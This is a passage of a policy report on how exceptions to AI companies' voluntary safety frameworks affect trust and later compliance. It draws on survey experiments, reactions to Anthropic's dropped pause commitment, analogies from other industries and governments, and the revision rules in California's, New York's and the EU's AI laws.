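The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the effect of new information in 2012, with a less striking result. According to Levy and colleagues' account of the study, 39 percent approved of a president who backed down after learning something new and 33 percent approved of one who had never made a threat, a difference that was not statistically significant. A good reason can therefore remove most or all of the penalty, but it is less certain that it can make a leader more popular than a consistent one. *Is There a Trump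 Effect?* found that a justification also helped Donald Trump, among both opponents and supporters.

The penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a war is less well established. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and again found that respondents punished empty threats. But they were no less supportive of a president who went to war after promising not to.

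An AI lab's commitment to pause resembles both kinds of statement. It names a trigger and a response, as the threat does, but it also promises restraint, like the promise to stay out, and the company breaks it by going ahead. The experiments suggest anything from a large penalty to none, depending on which resemblance matters more to people.

Levy and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference. In his threat, the president said exactly when he would act, so respondents could easily see that he had not. They may have taken his promise to stay out as temporary. If this explanation is right, a lab that names a precise threshold exposes itself to more criticism than one that promises to keep risk at an appropriate level, even if both release the same model.

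### Announced, explained and silent exceptions

A lab that announces an exception without giving a reason is most like the president who backs down and says nothing more. A lab that explains itself should do better, but probably not as well as the president in the survey, because respondents read as fact that he had new information and that experts agreed with him, while people who read a lab's explanation have to decide whether to believe it. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on its own, so a lab might benefit from having outside specialists confirm its reasons.

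Some of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment were easy to check, such as the lack of strong American regulation, but nobody could check its main argument, which was a prediction about its rivals.

None of the surveys included a reversal that the president tried to hide. The nearest comparison to a silent revision discovered later is the false promises in the trust game, but those were plainly deliberate, whereas a company may have failed to disclose an edit by oversight. People's reaction would depend on whether they believed the silence was deliberate. If the company explains the edit only after someone finds it, the explanation may also persuade fewer people, because they have a reason to doubt its other statements.

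The participants in these experiments most resemble members of the public with little at stake. Employees have a longer relationship with a company and know more about it. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a theory that betrayal does more damage in established relationships, so employees may react more strongly than students did to an anonymous partner. Regulators can often demand documents, so they have less need to guess at a company's character. Investors may welcome a broken safety promise if they think keeping it would have reduced profits.

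Approving of a decision is also different from expecting the person who made it to keep later promises. Someone can dislike a decision and still trust the person who made it, or approve of it and conclude that similar promises mean little. Levy and colleagues partly addressed this by asking respondents whether other countries would believe the president's future threats and promises. Worries about the president's credibility abroad helped to explain disapproval of both kinds of reversal, more consistently than doubts about the president's competence did. But respondents were guessing what foreign governments would think rather than predicting what the president would do next.

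### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. They wrote that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the pause commitment. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center's own newsletter, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

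Anthropic dropped the pause commitment openly, and news outlets covered it at the time, so "quietly" describes that change poorly. The word fits many of the smaller changes better, since Zhu found that Anthropic had fully announced only a third of the material changes in the same revision. A single large exception may have led people to look for others, or the signatories may not have distinguished the large change from the smaller ones.

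The number of signatures doesn't measure how many people lost trust because of the dropped commitment. The statement also covers self-improving AI, lobbying and the concentration of power, and people could sign it over any of these. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who argues for faster AI development. Verdon seems unlikely to have wanted Anthropic to pause, and may have objected to the lobbying or to a company presenting itself as more responsible than its rivals. Some signatories, including a co-founder of Hugging Face and a co-founder of xAI, have worked for other AI companies.

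The signatories' choice of target is more informative. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, but the statement condemns only Anthropic by name. The reason given in its introduction is that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This fits the trust game, in which people were harder on a partner who had made promises than on one who had behaved identically without making any. Another explanation is the share offering, which gave critics a date and an audience. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presented the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding ahead of the offering.

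### Resignations

Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its stock offering, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over AI safety, spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day the shares began trading. More than 100 people at the protest called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

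These departures show that some insiders had lost confidence in Anthropic, but they are only loosely connected to its broken or weakened promises. Nolan reports that some of the researchers thought the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, which they could have believed even if Anthropic had never changed its framework.

An earlier reaction at OpenAI was more closely tied to a particular promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Leike also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders more broadly about the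 company's priorities, so the shortage was probably not his only reason for leaving.

Resignations can show what staff think, and they can also affect later compliance. If the employees who care most about a commitment leave when the company weakens it, fewer people remain to object the next time. The company would then be more likely to make another exception, even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

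### A share price that rose

Investors had little opportunity to react publicly when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, because its shares were not yet listed on a stock exchange. They bought shares in November, after the Center for AI Safety had published its statement. The offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The weakened commitments evidently did not deter enough investors to prevent an offering of this size, although nobody knows what price the shares would have reached if the commitments had not been weakened.

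The clearest reaction came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the pause in releasing new models. Nolan reports that Amodei had also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. The shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, which would be worth about $105 billion at the offering's valuation.

This doesn't show that investors reward companies for keeping safety promises. No written promise had required the pause, and the figure covers only the opening of one day's trading. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and investors who believed them might have taken the pause as a sign of an unusually powerful model. Others may have thought that better security would prevent an expensive accident, or that Amodei's proposals for regulation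 would hold back competitors. A proper test would compare the shares with those of similar companies over several days, for more than one such announcement.

The rise weakens the assumption that a company always loses investors' support by slowing down. It also makes investors' approval one more reason why even an uncommitted company might have paused.

### Three reactions that look alike

Critics of a broken promise may have changed their minds about the company, about voluntary commitments in general, or about nothing at all.

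Williams and Freund report that some observers lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because it had let them believe that its promise to pause was binding. These observers had reason to doubt the new commitments too. Williams and Freund think Anthropic can rebuild trust by following through on its new policy. This is consistent with the finding that participants in the trust game eventually relied more on conduct than on promises.

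One decision that hurts a lab's own interests may not be enough to settle how observers judge it. Two days after Anthropic announced its pause, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its interests, and sometimes does not. He added that at other times it is forced into a decision by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

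Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pause commitment may also have reduced trust in other companies' promises. An executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anyone who accepts this argument has less reason to blame Anthropic, but also less reason to believe any company that promises to pause on its own. An explanation about one badly designed test would not have cast doubt on other companies' promises in this way.

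Other observers had never believed the promise. Williams and Freund, for example, had doubted that Anthropic would pause. An analysis from Fudan University describes outside observers who linked Anthropic's calls for an industry-wide slowdown to its share offering and valuation. People who regard safety commitments as marketing have little trust to lose when a company withdraws one, though they may criticise the company as loudly as those who believed it.

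Researchers could separate these reactions by surveying people before and after a revision about how likely the company and its rivals are to keep specific promises.

| Expectations of the company | Expectations of its rivals | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same | People trust the company less |
| Fall | Fall | People trust voluntary commitments less |
| Low before, and stay low | Stay the same | People never believed the promise |
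| High before, and stay high | Stay the same | People accepted the explanation or did not notice the change |

The public reactions to Anthropic's changes can't replace such a survey, because they don't measure what the same people expected beforehand or track how expectations changed over time. People who speak publicly are also a self-selected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revision disappoints 10 percent of the people who follow a company. If 5 percent of the disappointed speak publicly, compared with 0.5 percent of everyone else, then disappointed people will make up 53 percent of those speaking, despite being only 10 percent of followers. A petition is even more skewed, because it records only the people who agree with it. Public reactions can also understate disappointment if employees keep quiet to protect their jobs or the value of their shares.

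Forecasting questions could start to fill the gap, especially questions about promises with dates. Forecasters could estimate the chance that Anthropic will meet the deadlines for its next two policy proposals, or that OpenAI will publish its revised framework by a given month. If they updated their estimates regularly, a sudden fall just after an exception would be evidence that the exception had lowered expectations. Similar questions about rival companies would help show whether it had damaged trust in one lab or in all of them.

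## What happened when other industries and governments made exceptions to their own rules?

The oldest safety framework dates from September 2023, so nobody knows how an AI company behaves ten years after an exception. Researchers have measured some of what followed when chemical companies, companies with climate targets, European governments, American carmakers and corporate borrowers departed from older rules that applied to them. The cases differ in who allowed the exception, how public it was, and what the rule-breaker had to give in return.

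### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code set out more than 100 management practices, including ones for preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

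Members had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but each company chose how much to reduce and how. Once a year they assessed their own progress and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company that fell behind therefore had something like a permanent waiver, which it didn't have to request or pay for and which the public didn't hear about.

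King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked anyway. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the researchers could compare members with non-members across 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as a poor performer.

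Poor performers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in two of the four main statistical models. In the other two, which rely on the few companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was not statistically significant. None of the models showed members improving faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully report progress even while improving more slowly than non-members.

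Companies that join a code may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to correct for this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They also found no improvement, and eventually estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent.

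The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66, which would be about 15 percent from the same starting point. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

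One possible explanation is that an explosion does much of its damage to the company itself, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A code without penalties may help companies do what is already in their interest and achieve little where it isn't. If so, AI labs should keep promises that protect their own property, such as securing model weights, more reliably than promises to pause. By the end of 2024, however, companies had given less public evidence of securing weights than of keeping any other White House commitment.

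From 2005, the association required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

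Andrew King, who carried out the original study with Michael Lenox, was more optimistic. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he said the industry had at first shown some resistance to his findings but then added outside verification and a way to discipline members, and he thought newer research showed a benefit. But he published that research in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it is very unlikely to have measured the requirement's effect. The programme still exists, and the association says nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits (American Chemistry Council, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025).

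Before Responsible Care, an accident at one chemical company could damage the others, because the public did not distinguish between them. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover had increased after a major industry crisis and fell once the programme began. The programme may therefore have protected companies' reputations without making them cut pollution any faster.

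AI frameworks have the same basic weakness, since each company sets its own targets and judges its own progress, but outsiders have a harder time detecting the consequences. King and Lenox had ten years of compulsory emissions reports and data on more than a thousand companies outside the programme. No comparable figures exist for how safely AI companies handle their models, and there are too few companies to form a comparison group. The certification studies also suggest that hiring auditors may not be enough, because Responsible Care certifiers examine a company's management system, and a company can have a good one while setting itself easy targets.

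### Emissions targets that disappeared

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a climate target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements when that year came. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline had instead set two new targets, to cut its carbon emissions roughly in half by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

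*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported an emissions target ending in 2020 to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data from businesses. It counted only long-term targets that covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Press releases about the outcome | Covered by the media |
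|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 12 | 48 |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it before 2021 | 320 | 31% | 0 | 0 |

Some of the 320 had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But among the companies whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate from published emissions, 63 percent would have missed their target. If the same were true of all 320, then about 290 companies failed, or 28 percent of the total, rather than the 88 that reported failing. The pandemic does not explain why the 320 stopped reporting, because only 15 percent of them stopped in 2020.

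Jiang and colleagues found that companies that reported a failure saw no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, shareholder proposals about the environment, or environmental ratings generally. However, one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. This fits the idea that an exception damages a company's reputation most when a committed company would have been unlikely to make it.

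Announcing a target, by contrast, had brought companies more favourable media coverage and higher environmental ratings. Companies could therefore gain from making a promise without losing anything if they broke it, which Jiang and colleagues call a "free lunch".

Only FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan attracted media coverage for missing their targets, and all three had openly admitted it in their sustainability reports. Over the twelve trading days around the news, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6 percent worse than expected and FedEx's about 4 percent worse. Sixteen companies had explicitly admitted failure, so roughly one in five of these got coverage, compared with none of the 392 that had been vaguer or had said nothing. These numbers are tiny, and two share prices prove little, but they show a weakness in the theory that outsiders punish hidden exceptions most severely,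 which applies only if somebody finds the exceptions.

Jiang and colleagues also report that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, which resembles a precedent effect between companies. The researchers think these companies may have noticed that nobody checked the results, and so announced targets they did not intend to meet. Another possible explanation is that the most committed companies set targets first, and less committed ones joined once targets had become normal. In that case, the later companies would have performed worse even if every early failure had been widely reported.

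The four Seoul signatories that let their deadline lapse followed the same pattern. But outsiders watch the leading AI companies far more closely than they watch most companies with climate targets, so a large AI company would struggle to drop an entire framework unnoticed. Zhu's counts of silent changes suggest that it could more easily drop a single commitment within a framework.

Stricter disclosure rules may not solve this problem on their own. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 34 percent of the targets disappeared, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Companies under more scrutiny may find it safer to drop a target than to miss it. It is also possible that companies elsewhere exaggerated their successes.

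### The European deficit rule

Countries that share the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income, because heavy borrowing by one could harm the rest. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a timetable for enforcing this limit. The European Commission proposes each step, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, votes on it. The Council first declares a deficit excessive and recommends a remedy. If the government does too little, the Council can order it to act, and then fine it. In 1997 the countries' leaders urged the Council "always to impose sanctions" on a government that failed to take the necessary steps.

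Germany and France, the two largest economies in the euro area, both reached this stage in 2003. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) describes what happened. The Council had told France to correct its deficit by 2004. In the autumn of 2003, the Commission concluded that neither country had done enough. It proposed giving both an extra year and asked the Council to give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

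On 25 November 2003 the Council voted on the proposals, which did not get the required two-thirds majority. The ministers then adopted conclusions in which they welcomed public promises by France and Germany to bring their deficits below 3 percent by 2005, and agreed to hold the procedures "in abeyance for the time being". The exception was made openly and had an end date, and the two governments gave nothing in return except these promises.

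The Commission sued and won a partial victory in July 2004. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (European Court of Justice, 2004), the court's summary of its ruling, explains that the Council could disagree with the Commission about the economy but could not depart from its own procedural rules. Those rules listed the only situations in which the Council could suspend a procedure, and a promise from the government concerned was not one of them, so the court annulled the conclusions. But the court also held that it could not annul the failed vote, because failing to reach a majority is not a decision. The ministers would therefore not have broken the law if they had stopped after the vote instead of writing down a new arrangement.

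The ruling changed little in practice. Tim King's *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (2004) reported that the Commission had decided to make no new proposals until the autumn, and that the Council appeared to be free to ignore them. In 2005 the governments rewrote the pact to give more weight to the state of the economy and allow more flexibility.

There was a respectable reason to reform the Stability and Growth Pact. A deficit grows automatically in a recession as tax revenue falls, so the original rule could force a government to cut spending at the worst time. Whether the reform corrected a flaw or gave in to rule-breaking depended partly on the country. *A dynamic perspective for the reform of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2006) judged the old pact a success for almost all small and medium-sized members, but found that the large ones had a history of not following it, which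 the reform seemed only to condone. A year after the change, Schuknecht, Morris and Ongena (2006), in *The reform and implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact*, found that enforcement had become smoother, but that the demands on governments were rather lenient and progress was slow.

France then reported a deficit just under the limit for 2005, Germany got below it in 2006, a year late, and the Council closed both procedures in 2007. The wider record also looked good at first. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with the pact's main numerical rules, ignoring any legal exceptions. By this measure, more than 80 percent of members met the deficit and debt rules in 2007. But strong growth made both rules easy to meet, and few governments were keeping their spending in line with what their economies could sustain. Deficits rose sharply when the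 financial crisis came.

Between 1998 and 2021, governments complied with the rules in just over half of all cases. Sweden, Denmark and Finland complied in at least two thirds of cases, and France and Italy in a third or less. The 2003 exception cannot explain all of the noncompliance, because compliance with the spending rule, which the secretariat applied retrospectively, was already very low in the pact's first years.

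The evidence that the exception set a precedent is stronger for enforcement than for deficits. In 2004 the Council also declined to give Italy, another large country, the early warning the Commission had recommended. After the crisis, governments changed the voting rules so that some penalties would take effect unless a large majority of ministers objected. In 2016, when Spain and Portugal became liable for fines, the Commission proposed fines of zero and the Council agreed. That year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked why France had received so much leeway and answered "because it is France". Agence Europe (2024) reported that the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission on the rules, had criticised it for starting procedures too late against seven countries, including France.

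A smaller change to the pact allowed governments, from 2011, to miss two of their targets by up to 0.5 percent of national income and still count as broadly compliant. The average shortfall among countries that missed those targets then settled at about 0.5 percent, as governments started to treat the margin for error as part of their budget. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board calls this a "magnet" effect.

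Anthropic's Risk Reports may be a parallel. The first one published after the company allowed a 30-day lag used all 30 days. One report is too few to establish a pattern, but later ones will show whether 30 days has become the normal delay.

The Council's position is also similar to that of AI companies judging each other, because ministers who vote to punish another country may need leniency for their own in a few years. But the Council faced two outside checks that the labs lack. The Commission could put a breach on the agenda even when ministers preferred to ignore it, and a court could rule on whether the ministers had followed their own procedure. If OpenAI reinterpreted its halting rule in August 2026, no outside body had the job of objecting.

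### Car emissions and the moving deadline

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three pollutants by about 90 percent within five or six years. No manufacturer knew how to do this, and Congress wanted to force the industry to invent the technology. It set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, which was more than most cars cost.

The law let the head of the EPA postpone each deadline by one year, after public hearings, if a manufacturer showed that it had tried in good faith to meet the deadline and that the technology was not available. Postponement also had to be essential to the public interest. If the EPA postponed a deadline, it had to set interim standards as strict as the available technology allowed.

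The EPA first refused to postpone the 1975 deadline. Manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The judges worried that the agency would hold firm until the last moment and then relent because one large company could not comply. Ford appeared to be ahead of its rivals. If it invested in meeting the standard and the agency then relaxed the standard for everyone, Ford would have higher costs than the companies that had done less.

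In April 1973 the agency granted the extra year but set interim standards that cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to less than half the levels allowed in 1974, with stricter limits in California. To meet these standards, manufacturers fitted most American cars of the 1975 model year with the main new technology, catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones.

After the first exception to US car emission standards, Congress postponed the standards in 1974 during the oil crisis, the EPA did so again in 1975 over fears that catalytic converters emitted sulphuric acid, and Congress set new dates in 1977.

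| Pollutant | Original standard, in grams per mile | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | In force from 1981, with two more years for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Weakened to 1.0 from 1981, with 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

By 1977 the industry seems to have expected the deadline to move. Manufacturers prepared 1978 cars that did not meet the standard due that year and warned they would have to shut their factories if Congress did not act. Congress changed the law in August, just as production was starting. This is good evidence that earlier delays had shaped manufacturers' expectations, because making illegal cars would have been extremely risky for a company that expected the deadline to hold. Even so, the industry met two of the original standards within six years of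 the first deadline, and cars became much cleaner at each stage.

The interim standards are the most useful part for AI companies. Anthropic gave up some of its stronger security requirements partly because protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. A company in that position could postpone the requirement to a stated date and commit to the best protection available in the meantime. The court's concern about Ford also applies to AI companies, because if they expect everyone's rules to be relaxed at the last moment, the company that prepares most thoroughly for a threshold will have spent money that its rivals saved.

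The comparison fails in other ways. A laboratory can measure exhaust emissions to a fraction of a gram, but nobody has an equally reliable test for dangerous capabilities. Pollution also does damage gradually, so a five-year delay meant five more years of dirty air. Delaying safeguards for a model that could help cause a pandemic might do no harm, or might do harm that no later improvement could repair. Above all, carmakers had to persuade an agency, a court or Congress each time they wanted an extension, while an AI company can usually decide for itself that the technology it needs to comply is not ready.

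### Loans that lenders could call in

Companies often break the terms of their loans. Besides repaying the money, a borrower usually promises to keep certain measures of its financial health above or below a set limit. A typical promise, or covenant, is that the company's cash and other short-term assets will exceed the debts due within a year by some margin. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender may demand the whole loan back at once, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

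In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi examined the regulatory filings of American nonfinancial companies. Each year from 1996 to 2008, 10 to 20 percent of the companies reported breaching a financial covenant. Lenders rarely called in the loan and usually waived the breach or amended the agreement, often in return for a fee, a higher interest rate, more collateral or new limits on the company's spending.

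In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts tested whether these breaches affected investment. A company that breaks a covenant is often in trouble already, so it might cut its spending whatever the lender did. They therefore compared companies just on either side of a covenant limit, which are in nearly the same financial condition, though lenders gain power over only those that crossed it. Investment fell by roughly 13 percent when companies crossed the limit, and by more where lenders had more reason to distrust the managers.

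Nini, Smith and Sufi found that companies that breached loan covenants also made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debts, paid less to shareholders and were more likely to replace their chief executive. Their amended loan agreements contained tighter restrictions than before. Their profits and share prices then improved on average, so the lenders' involvement seems to have helped the companies too. These results don't directly measure whether the companies broke fewer covenants afterwards.

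In lending, an exception seems to make the next one less likely, or at least no more likely. The lender sets the limit well short of bankruptcy so that it can step in while the company can still change course. A breach is therefore expected, and it starts a negotiation. The price of an exception is high enough to discourage carelessness but low enough that the borrower would rather pay it than lose the loan, as the theory of escape clauses recommends.

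Loan covenants did weaken during the 2010s, but through new contracts rather than waivers. Lenders competed so hard to lend to heavily indebted companies that they stopped asking for regular financial tests, and most of these loans came to be "covenant-lite". An AI company under competitive pressure can similarly drop a commitment from the next version of its framework.

An AI company could copy the early trigger, which works like the buffer that Karnofsky suggested. It could also decide in advance what it will give up, such as the next product launch, if it reaches that trigger without its safeguards ready. But a borrower pays for a waiver because the lender can demand its money back. A lab that waives its own rule decides for itself whether to give anything up.

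### Which exceptions wore the rule down?

| Case | Who allowed the exception | What the rule-breaker gave in return | End date | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The companies' own association, by not acting | Nothing | None | Very little |
| Emissions targets | The company itself | Nothing | None, or a new target years later | Very little |
| European deficits | Other governments | A promise to do better | 2005 | Front-page news |
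| Car emissions | The EPA, then Congress | Stricter interim standards in 1975 | One year at first, then moved repeatedly | Public hearings and court rulings |
| Loan covenants | The lender | Fees, collateral and tighter terms | Set by the lender | The lender knows at once, and listed companies report material breaches |

Governments enforced the pact leniently after the 2003 exception to its deficit rule, even though the exception was widely known in Europe. But outsiders cannot penalize an exception they don't know about, as the vanished emissions targets show.

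End dates on exceptions worked only moderately well. Carmakers had their hydrocarbon deadline postponed four times, and by the fourth they were planning on the postponement. Still, each postponement required a new public decision, which doesn't happen once a target has been dropped.

Outside parties made a difference in some cases but not in others. The certifiers in Responsible Care and the ministers who judged France and Germany were all outsiders, but they changed little. A certifier loses little if a chemical plant keeps polluting, and the ministers had a reason to be lenient because any of them might be judged next. A lender, by contrast, loses its own money if the borrower fails. Whether the person granting a waiver suffers if the rule fails may therefore matter more than whether that person is an outsider.

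The clearest difference between these cases is whether the rule-breaker had to give up something of value in return for the exception. When it did, as with cars in 1975 and loans, conduct improved soon afterward. In the other cases, conduct was no better than that of comparable companies, or enforcement stayed weak. Both carmakers and borrowers faced a real threat if they refused. Carmakers accepted strict interim standards because the alternative was a ruinous fine, and borrowers accept new terms because the lender could call in the loan.

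Five cases are too few to establish which of these features affected later compliance, particularly because the features tend to occur together. Regulators and lenders who can refuse a waiver can also charge for it, set a deadline and demand information. The rules also differed in ways unrelated to exceptions. For instance, catalytic converters turned out to be feasible, while governments bound by spending rules face pressure to spend before every election.

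Most of the exceptions at AI companies resemble the emissions targets in one respect, because the company that wanted the exception also granted it. When Anthropic postponed its security study, though, it set a new date and met it. When it dropped its pause commitment, it offered regular Risk Reports in return. But Anthropic chose that concession itself and can weaken it, as it did when it let fewer employees see the full reports.

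Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an outside party with a say, because it can request an outside review of a Risk Report. But it cannot call in a loan, as a lender can, and its members have no more to lose than anyone else if a safeguard fails. The general public has the most at stake in an AI company's safety rules, but labs do not need the public's permission to waive them.

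## Can legal duties and revision rules keep an exception from becoming the norm?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework. The state's legislators found that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave the public enough consistent information, so they made the frameworks compulsory and let companies keep writing their own. New York has adopted a nearly identical law, and the European Union has an arrangement with stricter written terms. All three have rules for changing a framework, but a company can still lower its own standard under any of them.

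### What the law requires when a company changes its framework

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its procedure for updates. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. For example, a company has to describe how it defines its thresholds, but it can set them as high as it likes.

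Each company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define this phrase, so the company is the first to judge whether a change counts. The 30 days also appear to run from the change itself, which would let a company loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. A company moving that quickly would still have to publish a report with the new model, summarising what it had done to follow its framework, and careful readers might notice the change there.

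New York's RAISE Act has the same duty and deadline. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law in two ways that matter for revisions. The maximum fine triples after a company's first violation, so a repeated exception could cost more than the original one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also require companies to publish more information, and could probably demand a full list of changes without waiting for the legislature.

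In the European Union, the AI Act imposes the legal obligations, and companies can meet them by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or in another way (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the risks from their models acceptable (code text, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must assess the framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update describing how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the European AI Office within five business days.

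| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty after a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Changelog, and notice to the AI Office within five business days |
| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
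| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| May a company lower its own standard? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, but only while the framework stays state of the art and risks stay acceptable |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue, while the European maximum is $300 million. New York's legislators originally set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The American fines are so small that the bad publicity of a lawsuit matters more.

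Of the three, only the European code has an outside standard for the content of a framework, which is that it be state of the art. A regulator could argue that a company had weakened its framework too much to meet that standard. But the state of the art depends partly on what companies do, so if several loosened a similar rule, the standard might fall too.

California law requires a few protections that a company cannot remove by revising its framework. xAI removed anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation from its framework in June 2026, but SB 53 requires both even if a framework omits them. The law's protection is narrower than the one xAI dropped because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Those employees can report a breach of the framework directly to the Attorney General, which makes a secret waiver riskier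 for a company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

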